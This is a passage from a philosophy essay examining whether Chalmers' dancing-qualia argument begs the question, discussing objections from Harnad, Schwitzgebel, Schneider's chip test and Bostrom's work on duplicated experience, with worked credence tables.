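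He calls Chalmers' reasoning "argument by assumption". Only the subject could tell whether the flip has changed her feelings, and Chalmers has stipulated that it doesn't change what she says or does. Her failure to report a change follows from this stipulation, so it isn't evidence either way.

This is slightly unfair to Chalmers, who doesn't argue from the subject's silence alone. He agrees that if the material mattered, Ruth would see blue after the flip but still report red. He needs the noticing principle to conclude that this can't happen. But Harnad's point about the two kinds of noticing is a problem for that principle, because the argument works only if "notice" means the same thing throughout.

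| What "notice" means | Ruth can't notice the flip | An attentive person can notice a large change in experience |
|---|---|---|
| Form a new state that affects what she thinks, says or does | Guaranteed by the way the surgeons set up the circuits | True in familiar cases, but true here only if her colours can't change while function stays the same |
| Have an experience of the change | Uncertain, unless we already know that experience follows function | Plausible, at least if she remembers the earlier colour |

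On either meaning, the undecided woman can accept one of the two claims but has no independent reason to accept the other. Chalmers prefers the functional meaning. On that meaning, the noticing principle implies that an attentive person's colours can't change greatly unless something also changes in how her brain works. This is organizational invariance, restricted to large changes within one attentive person. Someone who is unsure whether colours can differ without a difference in function has the same reason to be unsure about this restricted version.

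Many people hold two beliefs that they have never compared. They think that two people with the same functional organization might see different colours, and that nobody could fail to notice her own colours changing in front of her. Chalmers uses the line of systems and the switch to show that these beliefs conflict, which isn't obvious beforehand. He doesn't beg the question against people who hold both, since they already accept the noticing principle. But they can resolve the conflict by giving up either belief, and the argument gives them no reason to keep the one about noticing.

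### Schwitzgebel's audience

Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion by considering whom Chalmers is trying to persuade. He starts with the fading qualia argument, which is meant for people who are unsure whether an all-silicon isomorph has any experience. The isomorph will say that it has vivid experiences of bright red. These people can't take its word for that, or they wouldn't need an argument.

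But the systems between the original person and the isomorph make the same claim, and Chalmers finds it implausible that any conscious one could be badly wrong. His audience must therefore trust a half-silicon system's reports of its experience while distrusting the isomorph's.

Schwitzgebel thinks this combination is unstable. A system with a single remaining neuron is so similar to the isomorph that anyone who distrusts one should distrust the other. He then picks two systems close together near the middle of the series. If the isomorph has no experience, we can reasonably assume that the system nearer to it has none either, but we can't assume this about the system nearer to the original person. The audience should distrust the claim to see bright red when it comes from the system nearer the isomorph, and it is hard to see why they should trust it from the other, which is only slightly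 different. They could extend their trust in ordinary people down the series or their distrust of the isomorph up it, and the argument gives them no reason to prefer either.

It wouldn't help to insist that genuine introspection is always right. People who believe this could say that the isomorph only appears to introspect, but they would then have to ask whether the intermediate systems genuinely introspect.

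Chalmers treats Joe differently from the isomorph because only Joe is conscious, so only Joe can be mistaken about his experience. But the same kind of process produces both reports. If this process can produce a false report when there is no experience, readers have little reason to think that it must produce a true one when the experience is faint.

This part of Schwitzgebel's objection applies less well to a change of colour. Suppose Ruth's duplicate sees blue when it looks at the apple and calls the colour "red". Like each of Locke's two men, it isn't mistaken. Someone can therefore suspect that the duplicate's colours are inverted without distrusting anything it says about its experience, and so has no distrust to extend up the series. The subject with the switch may also be almost entirely biological, if the surgeons replace a small colour area first.

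For the dancing qualia argument, Schwitzgebel relies on an explanation of how the mistake would happen, using a model he admits is a cartoon. In the model, an introspection module checks on experience by querying other parts of the brain. To check for a red experience, it sends a query to the visual area and forms a judgement from the signal it gets back. If surgeons replace the visual area with silicon that produces a blue experience, the module still gets the signal that used to mean red, so we should expect Ruth to say that nothing has changed.

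He compares this with looking at a tree fifty feet away in good light. Your eyesight is reliable in these conditions, and you can see that the tree is green. Now someone swaps it for a red tree and puts a device between you and it that converts the red light into green. You will still think the tree is green, and nobody would be surprised by your mistake.

A defender of Chalmers can object that this is the wrong picture of introspection. Someone can put a device between you and a tree, but perhaps there is no room for one between Ruth and her own experience. Schwitzgebel therefore considers a second model, in which the introspection module's representations determine her experience. To change the colours she experiences, the surgeons would have to replace the module with one that represents everything in a functionally identical way. She would then have no concept or memory with which to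 notice the difference.

He thinks something similar may happen in everyday life, when a person blinks and sees a slightly different shade of maroon without realizing it. He acknowledges that red and green differ far more, and that people's concepts and memories normally help them tell those colours apart. The example therefore makes Ruth's failure easier to understand, but it doesn't show that a failure on this scale is likely.

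Schwitzgebel accepts something close to Chalmers' conclusion for another reason. He argues that the universe probably contains many species that behave in sophisticated ways and are built very differently from us, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's introspection, but it concerns whether other creatures have experience at all, so it gives no particular reason to think that Ruth's duplicate sees red.

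### What ordinary cases support

Chalmers' most direct answer to the charge is that he has learned from experience that people are right about their experience. He says one of the most salient empirical facts about consciousness is that beings with the necessary concepts can form reasonable judgements about it. If he is right, the undecided woman has an independent reason to accept the noticing principle.

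*Fading qualia* questions how much evidence of this kind we have. We mostly find out what people are experiencing by asking them, so we can't use their answers to check whether they are right. A person has the same problem when checking her own judgements. Some evidence doesn't depend on taking people at their word. We could see whether someone contradicts herself about what she saw at noon, or screams while denying that anything hurts. We could also point out that she is reliable about other subjects, such as history and chemistry. None of this is strong evidence, and to use the scream we must assume we know which behaviour goes with which experience.

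Suppose, though, that ordinary people really are good judges of their experience. The essay compares two principles that would both fit this fact.

- No rational being without a functional pathology can be systematically out of touch with its experiences.
- No rational being without a functional pathology can be systematically out of touch with its experiences *if it is, and always has been, made of what humans are made of*.

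Chalmers needs the unrestricted principle. Someone who thinks the material matters can accept the restricted principle, which doesn't apply to Joe, or to Ruth once she has a chip in her head. Everyone whose judgements we have ever relied on was made of the usual human material, so the success of those judgements supports both principles equally.

New experiments wouldn't help, since a subject with silicon circuits would say the same thing whichever principle is true. The essay allows that, while the chips are working, the subject might have evidence in her own experience that nobody else has. But she couldn't keep it, because her judgements at the end would be the same whatever she had experienced.

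Chalmers could reply that we generalize beyond our evidence all the time. When we find that copper conducts electricity, we don't add "if it has always been on Earth", and the restricted principle contains a similar extra condition. This reply is reasonable and gives the simpler principle some advantage. But if we prefer that principle because it is simpler, we could argue for organizational invariance in the same way, without the thought experiment in which surgeons install a switch, because a law that mentions only organization is simpler than one that also mentions materials.

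Another reason for caution is that in every familiar case of a noticed colour change, experience and brain function have changed together. We would have the same evidence if noticing depended only on the change in function. Similarly, the owner of the spring balance might have tested it in every kitchen on Earth and concluded that it always shows how much flour is in the bag. She couldn't have learned from those tests what would happen on the moon, because the flour's pull on the spring had always matched the amount of flour.

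So ordinary cases give the noticing principle only slight support when a change doesn't affect how the brain works, and that support comes entirely from a preference for simple generalizations. The central charge therefore survives in a qualified form. The undecided woman has some reason to accept the principle Chalmers needs, but it is much weaker than his confidence suggests.

### The same charge against the critics

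One might object that critics could make this complaint about any valid argument. If the premises are true, the conclusion can't be false, so in a sense the premises already contain it. *Fading qualia* remarks that any valid argument starts to look question-begging if you examine it for long enough, and doesn't hold this against Chalmers.

But some valid arguments do tell us something. If a notice in a lift gives its limit as 400 kilograms, and the five people who want to use it weigh 450 kilograms together, it follows that they are too heavy for it. Someone with no opinion about this would have good reason to accept the conclusion after reading the notice and weighing the people. The protest doesn't remove the difficulty with the noticing principle, which is that someone undecided about the duplicate has no similar way to find out whether the principle holds when function stays the same.

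Functionalists also accuse their critics of begging the question. These critics often describe a system with the right functional organization, suppose that it has no experience, and treat it as a counterexample. Cole (1994), in *Thought and qualia*, answers that supposing this is supposing that functionalism is false, which "cannot be the basis of an adequate argument". *Function and Phenomenology* quotes him and makes the same complaint about Block's nation organized like a brain. It also makes it about Chalmers, whom strict functionalists accuse of assuming that experience and function are different things, while critics of his thought experiments accuse him of assuming that the two can't vary independently.

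Cole is right that anyone who offers a duplicate without experience as proof that functionalism is false begs the question. But Chalmers' critics say only that he hasn't given us enough reason to rule out such a duplicate, and they can say this without claiming that one exists. Harnad makes clear that he isn't asserting that there could be one, and Schwitzgebel argues for a conclusion similar to Chalmers'. Chalmers doesn't beg the question either when he supposes that Ruth's duplicate sees blue, because he supposes it in order to see what follows. So Cole's countercharge stops the critics from claiming to have shown that the duplicate sees something else, but it gives the undecided woman no reason to accept the noticing principle.

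### Whether our own colours are dancing

Chalmers also defends the noticing principle by arguing that, without it, we could not be confident that our own colours are stable. If the colours you see depended on molecular details that make no difference to function, they might change from moment to moment, as those details do. Chalmers thinks we dismiss this possibility because we assume we would notice. If we accept that Ruth could miss such a change, we can no longer rely on that assumption in our own case.

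The restricted principle protects anyone who has always been made of ordinary human material, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the details of that material determined the colours a person sees, she couldn't notice when those colours changed, even though she was entirely biological. Chalmers' warning is therefore a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that colours depend on such details.

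This is less of a difficulty for a biological theorist who thinks that only the general kind of material matters, since neurons stay neurons from one minute to the next. She rules out dancing colours by relying on a theory about what colours depend on, not on whether anyone would notice the change. Chalmers also relies on such a theory when he says that colours depend on organization.

She could also borrow a comparison from Chalmers, who says we should take dancing qualia no more seriously than the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago. We reject that idea even though we can't disprove it. She can likewise reject the idea that her colours are dancing now, and still leave open what would happen to Ruth.

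*Fading qualia* is more pessimistic about answering the sceptic. It considers the possibility that human beings are always wrong about their experience because of what they are made of. Evolution can't rule this out, because a creature that judges its experiences correctly has no more offspring than a functionally identical one that doesn't. Simplicity can't rule it out either, according to the essay, because the hypothesis isn't especially complicated. The point about simplicity seems right for a constant error, such as everyone's colours being paler than they think, but it is less convincing for colours that keep changing, since a theory on which they stay the same is simpler. So the worry that our own colours are dancing is easier to answer than the more general worry that we have always been wrong about them.

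Even if giving up the noticing principle did lead to scepticism, that wouldn't show the principle to be true, because scepticism might be correct. The essay suggests that this consequence would give us a practical reason to accept the principle for some purposes. People who study consciousness have to rely on what they know about their own experience, and their work can't succeed if that knowledge is worthless. So while they are doing that work, they may reasonably assume that rational people judge their experiences correctly.

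This reason doesn't extend to every decision. In the essay's example, scientists have to make some assumption about how a drug works because they couldn't develop it otherwise. If the assumption is true, the drug is safe. They are right to make the assumption while they develop the drug, but a patient would be unwise to take the drug on that basis if nobody had tested its safety. A philosopher can likewise assume the noticing principle while working on a theory of consciousness, but Ruth would need better evidence before she let surgeons replace her brain.

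## What imagining yourself duplicated can and cannot show

The description of an imagined duplication fixes certain facts, but a conclusion about colour always needs something more. This is true whether people imagine going through the switch and reporting what they see, waking up as the duplicate, or existing alongside a duplicate without knowing which of the two they are. Many people reason about duplication this way, by putting themselves in the subject's place and asking what they would find. Ruth might similarly expect the best evidence to come from having the operation herself, because she would have the apple in front of her while everyone else would have only her words to go on.

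### You undergo the switch and report

In this thought experiment, surgeons put a silicon copy of your colour circuit beside the original, with a switch between the two. They flip the switch while you stare at an apple, and you say "still red". The copy sends the same signals as the original, so you would say this even if the apple now looked a different colour to you. Your report therefore can't show that the colour stayed the same.

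Suppose, for illustration, that before the operation you think it 40 per cent likely that the silicon circuit gives you the same colours as your neurons, 20 per cent likely that it gives you different colours, and 40 per cent likely that it gives you no colour experience. To update these figures by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, you multiply each one by the probability of what happened if the corresponding hypothesis were true, then divide each product by the sum of all three.

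| What the silicon circuit gives you | Credence before | Probability of "still red" | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same colours | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 40% |
| different colours | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| no colour experience | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 40% |

The products add up to 1, so the final figures are the same as the starting ones. Any other starting figures would also remain unchanged, even after a thousand flips in a thousand patients.

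Chalmers grants that a report of constant red would not be a proof, but he thinks such evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute". He is probably right about how people would react. A patient who calmly describes a red apple while a surgeon works the switch would convince most onlookers. But the remark is hard to reconcile with his own point that we know in advance what the patient will report.

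Someone who accepts the noticing principle will think the probability that the colours are different is much lower than 20 per cent. But she will think this before the operation, and the report won't lower her estimate further.

### Schneider's chip test

A report can be evidence when it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) describes a test that seems to meet this condition. You stay awake while surgeons put a chip in place of a part of your brain that is responsible for some aspect of your consciousness. If a piece of your visual field disappears, you will probably notice, which would suggest that the chip is made of the wrong material. If engineers still couldn't make a working chip after years of trying, perhaps we should conclude that the material doesn't give rise to experience. If the chips work, the material is suitable in principle,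 though a machine built from it might still lack the organization needed for experience.

Schneider thinks it is probably a mistake to assume that brain chips will function exactly like the tissue they replace. They may be faster or cruder. So nothing guarantees what you will say with the chips in place, and a chip can fail.

Suppose you again start out 40 per cent confident that the chip would give you the same colours, 20 per cent that it would give you different colours, and 40 per cent that it would give you none. You are certain to report no change in the first case, but have a one in two chance of doing so in the second and a one in four chance in the third. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching chance gives 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The first is 67 per cent of the total, so a report of no change would raise your confidence in the same colours from 40 per cent to 67.

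But the one in two and the one in four need justification. You will report a change only if the chip sends your brain different signals, so these figures assume that a chip with the wrong effect on experience will also tend to get the signals wrong. That may be true of crude chips. But as engineers improve the signals, all three probabilities approach 1, so the test becomes less informative the closer the chip comes to duplicating the tissue. When the match is perfect, the test is the same as Chalmers' switch. A failed test wouldn't count against organizational invariance either, because a chip that changes what you say doesn't share the organization of the part it replaced.

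Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the test can't convince the people who want it. Schwitzgebel later raised the same objection against Chalmers. Anyone who distrusts a patient with a wholly silicon brain when she says "I'm conscious just as before" has no good reason to trust what she said while her brain was being replaced. Replacing the brain gradually doesn't help, they add, because people sometimes make a mistake more easily in small steps than all at once.

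Schneider considered a related worry about "sham qualia" chips, which would fool the rest of the brain into believing that experience was still there. She answered that systematically deceiving someone about her vision would take a lot of extra engineering, and that the researchers would know what they had built. She also proposed, half in jest, a global ban on such chips. In a note below her reply, Schwitzgebel doubted that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. He and Udell explain in their paper that nobody would need to intend the deception. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, engineers who aim only to reproduce a region's signals will make a sham chip without knowing it.

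Udell and Schwitzgebel do find a use for gradual replacement. Some theorists think that experience depends on organization at a scale which ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. A patient's reports during the replacement might expose a mismatch at that scale that would go unnoticed in a finished copy. The test would then help to establish whether a machine is Ruth's duplicate, but it wouldn't settle which colours her duplicate sees.

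### You wake as the duplicate

In one thought experiment, you fall asleep in a scanner and wake up as a digital duplicate, with an apple on the table. By stipulation, you remember arriving at the clinic, call the apple "red", and judge that nothing about your vision has changed. It is natural to picture the apple as red and conclude from this that a duplicate sees red.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions built into the wording. Saying that "you wake" assumes that somebody is conscious, which rules out the possibility that a duplicate has no experience. You also imagine the apples with the brain you have now, so they look the way apples look to you, and picturing them doesn't show how they would look to the duplicate.

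You could picture a blue apple instead. Most people who try this also imagine being shocked, which the case rules out, because the duplicate does and thinks whatever you would have done and thought on seeing a red one. To imagine the case correctly, you would have to picture a blue apple, call it "red" without hesitation, and feel that it was just what you expected. This isn't especially hard to do, and it amounts to imagining Locke's example of the man with the flowers from the man's own point of view.

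You cannot, however, picture a duplicate without experience from the inside, because it has no inside. Nobody can picture dreamless sleep from the inside either, yet people do sleep without dreaming, so this doesn't show that the case makes no sense, although people sometimes take it that way. What you can and can't imagine in the duplicate's place largely reflects how imagination works, and it is very little evidence about which of the three hypotheses is true.

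### Direct awareness as evidence

A defender of first-person evidence can answer that picturing yourself as the duplicate is a poor substitute for being it. On this view, if you woke as the duplicate and saw an apple, you would be directly aware of its colour, and that experience would be part of your evidence. A duplicate with no experience would make all the same claims but lack that evidence.

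This has some merit. A dreamer can be sure she is awake, but it doesn't obviously follow that you don't know you are awake now. Similarly, an unconscious duplicate's claim to see red doesn't show that a conscious one fails to know that it sees something. Most of us would also find it strange to be told that our only reason for thinking we are conscious is that we are inclined to say so.

On the other side, evidence should be able to affect what someone believes. The conscious duplicate and the unconscious one go through the same steps and reach the same confidence, so it is hard to see how experience could have led the conscious one there. A reader of Schneider's post suggested giving an honest machine a green button to press if it had established by Descartes' reasoning ("I think, therefore I am") that it was conscious. Schwitzgebel replied that he could write a little program that announced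 it had done so. A duplicate of Ruth would think far more carefully than his program, but it would be organized as she is, so if Ruth would press the button, the duplicate would too, with or without experience.

Philosophers haven't settled this, but the question about colour may not depend on it. If direct awareness is evidence, and the duplicate knows it is the duplicate, it can reject the hypothesis that it has no experience. With the invented figures from before, the probability of "same colours" then rises from 40 to 67 per cent and that of "different colours" from 20 to 33, so the first is still twice as likely as the second. To change that ratio, the duplicate would have to compare its colour with Ruth's, but it is directly aware only of its own. It has her memories of apples, but it may recall them in its own colours rather than hers, much as van Heuveln and colleagues argued about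 memory across the switch.

Ruth is in no better position to know whether her duplicate sees the same colours. She may be directly aware of red, and completely certain of it, but that certainty covers only what she herself sees.

The switch looks more promising, because the same person would have both colour experiences. If direct awareness is evidence and the flip turns red into blue, you would have evidence after the flip that you didn't have before. But you would still judge that the apple was as red as ever, and your credences would be the ones in the table. Oddly, you would have evidence that you could never believe, mention or act on. Some philosophers will accept this, while others will deny that it counts as evidence.

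### Original or duplicate?

The remaining case has no switch and no comparison. Technicians scan you as you sleep, build a duplicate, and put the two of you in identical rooms, each with an apple. Neither knows whether it is the original or the duplicate, and both wonder about this in the same words. You are conscious, so you might reason: "If duplicates had no experience, I could easily have been the one without any. I do have experience, so it is more likely that duplicates are conscious."

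The reasoning works only if an unconscious duplicate is among those you might have been. Suppose you are one of two guests asleep in a hostel, and the owner wakes either both of you or just one, picked at random. If you find yourself awake, that is evidence that she woke both, since you would certainly be awake in that case and had only an even chance otherwise. In a second hostel, the owner either fills both beds or leaves one empty. If you wake up in one of them, it is less clear that this is evidence about the other bed, because an empty bed contains no one you might have been.

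If an unconscious duplicate is like the guest who overslept, you could have been that duplicate, so the probability of finding yourself conscious is 1 if duplicates are conscious and one half if they aren't, a ratio of 2 to 1. If it is like the empty bed, you could not have been it, so the probability is 1 either way and the ratio is 1 to 1.

Both ratios depend on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you had been picked at random from those you might have been. Under its main rival, the self-indication assumption, your existence is a reason to think that there are many people, because a larger population is more likely to include any particular person. This rule favours a full hostel over a half-empty one. It also gives 2 to 1 in favour of a conscious duplicate even if only conscious beings count, because a conscious duplicate would make two of them instead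 of one.

Here are the results with the same invented credences, again only as an illustration.

| Rule for those you might have been | Same colours | Different colours | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you take your own consciousness into account | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Self-sampling, and the unconscious duplicate counts | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Self-sampling, and only conscious beings count | 40% | 20% | 40% |
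| Self-indication, whether or not it counts | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Philosophers disagree about which row to believe, which is a question about probability. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, for example, contends that anyone who rejects self-indication must accept the doomsday argument, according to which our place in the order of human births shows that humanity will probably end fairly soon. Whichever row you believe, you learn nothing about colour. "Same colours" remains twice as likely as "different colours", because on both hypotheses there are two conscious beings in the two rooms.

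Looking at an apple after being duplicated can't tell you whether the duplicate sees the same colours as the original. If their colours differed, only one of you would see red, so seeing red would favour the same colours if you knew that the red you see is the original's. But if you are the duplicate and see blue, you call it "red" just as confidently. You can tell how the apple looks to you now, but not whether apples looked that way to the person who went into the scanner.

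The calculation also relies on direct awareness of one's own experience. A duplicate with no experience would work through the same table and conclude that duplicates are probably conscious. The argument therefore helps only someone who has a better reason than her own judgement to think she is conscious, and an unconscious duplicate would also insist that it had such a reason.

### Two experiences or one

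The table also relies on the assumption that two conscious beings with exactly the same experience have two experiences between them. Bostrom (2006) defends this assumption in *Quantity of experience*. He asks whether two brains that match atom for atom have one experience each or share a single one. Suppose someone copies a brain that is in severe pain. If the two brains share one experience, the copying adds no pain, which Bostrom finds hard to believe. He also points out that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. If matching brains shared one experience, nothing anybody did could then cause any pain. Sharing would also mean that your brain might start producing experience at 10.32 tonight, because it had reached a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10.34.

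Bostrom found only one philosopher, Zuboff, who had explicitly taken the opposite view. Zuboff used it to argue that there is just one person in all conscious life.

Bostrom uses a thought experiment to find out where a second experience begins. He imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a program that he assumes is conscious. Engineers slide a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire. No current was crossing between the two halves, so the signals stay the same. But before the insulation was added, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half. Now it can't, so there are two computers. Bostrom holds that one stream of experience becomes two at this step. He thinks that with unreliable components there could even be a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85.

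Bostrom assumes that matching brains have matching experiences, and that two computers running the same program do too, so the quality of the experience stays the same throughout. If the program saw apples as blue, adding the insulation results in two experiences of blue apples. Ruth can use his argument to count the experiences there would be if she and her duplicate both saw red, but not to work out whether a silicon duplicate would see red, because the argument starts from systems made of the same material.

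Bostrom's conclusion still matters to the two rooms. Suppose he is wrong, and exactly matching experiences count as one. Then there is one experience if the duplicate sees the same colours as you, and two if it sees different ones. Someone who used the self-indication rule and counted experiences would favour "different colours" over "same colours" by 2 to 1, without having learned anything about brains, silicon or sight. That should make us wary of drawing any conclusion about colour from counting.

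### What the cases are good for

Imagining yourself duplicated can help reveal premises hidden by the wording of a case. One way to find them is to retell the story without "you". Technicians start the duplicate, its camera turns towards an apple, and it says "red". Hardly anyone who hears this version immediately concludes that the apple looks red to the duplicate. If that conclusion seemed obvious when you were the one waking up, it was because the word "you" presupposed that the duplicate had experiences, and you filled in the colour from your own imagination.

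The cases also show what each answer commits you to. If you think silicon would change your colours, you have to accept that during the operation you could look as hard as you can at an apple that now looks blue to you and sincerely say that its colour hasn't changed. If you think a duplicate would have no experience, you have to accept that it would be convinced of its own consciousness by every argument that convinces you of yours. People who expect the same colours avoid both of these consequences, but they can't use the operation to confirm their view.

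The cases do refute one popular claim, that a person could tell if their colours had changed. People on both sides make it. Some say that they would have noticed a change, so there can't have been one, and others that they would know at once if they woke up as a machine. But noticing a change would affect what you think or do, if only by causing a moment's pause or a private doubt. If silicon gives you a doubt that neurons would not have given you, your organization has changed and you are not a duplicate. In a true duplicate, a difference in colour would not affect even what you are inclined to think, so you couldn't use it to decide anything. Suppose a patient plans to try a perfectly matched silicon circuit for a week and go back to her neurons if the colours are wrong. She will be satisfied with the colours at the end of the week whether or not they have changed.
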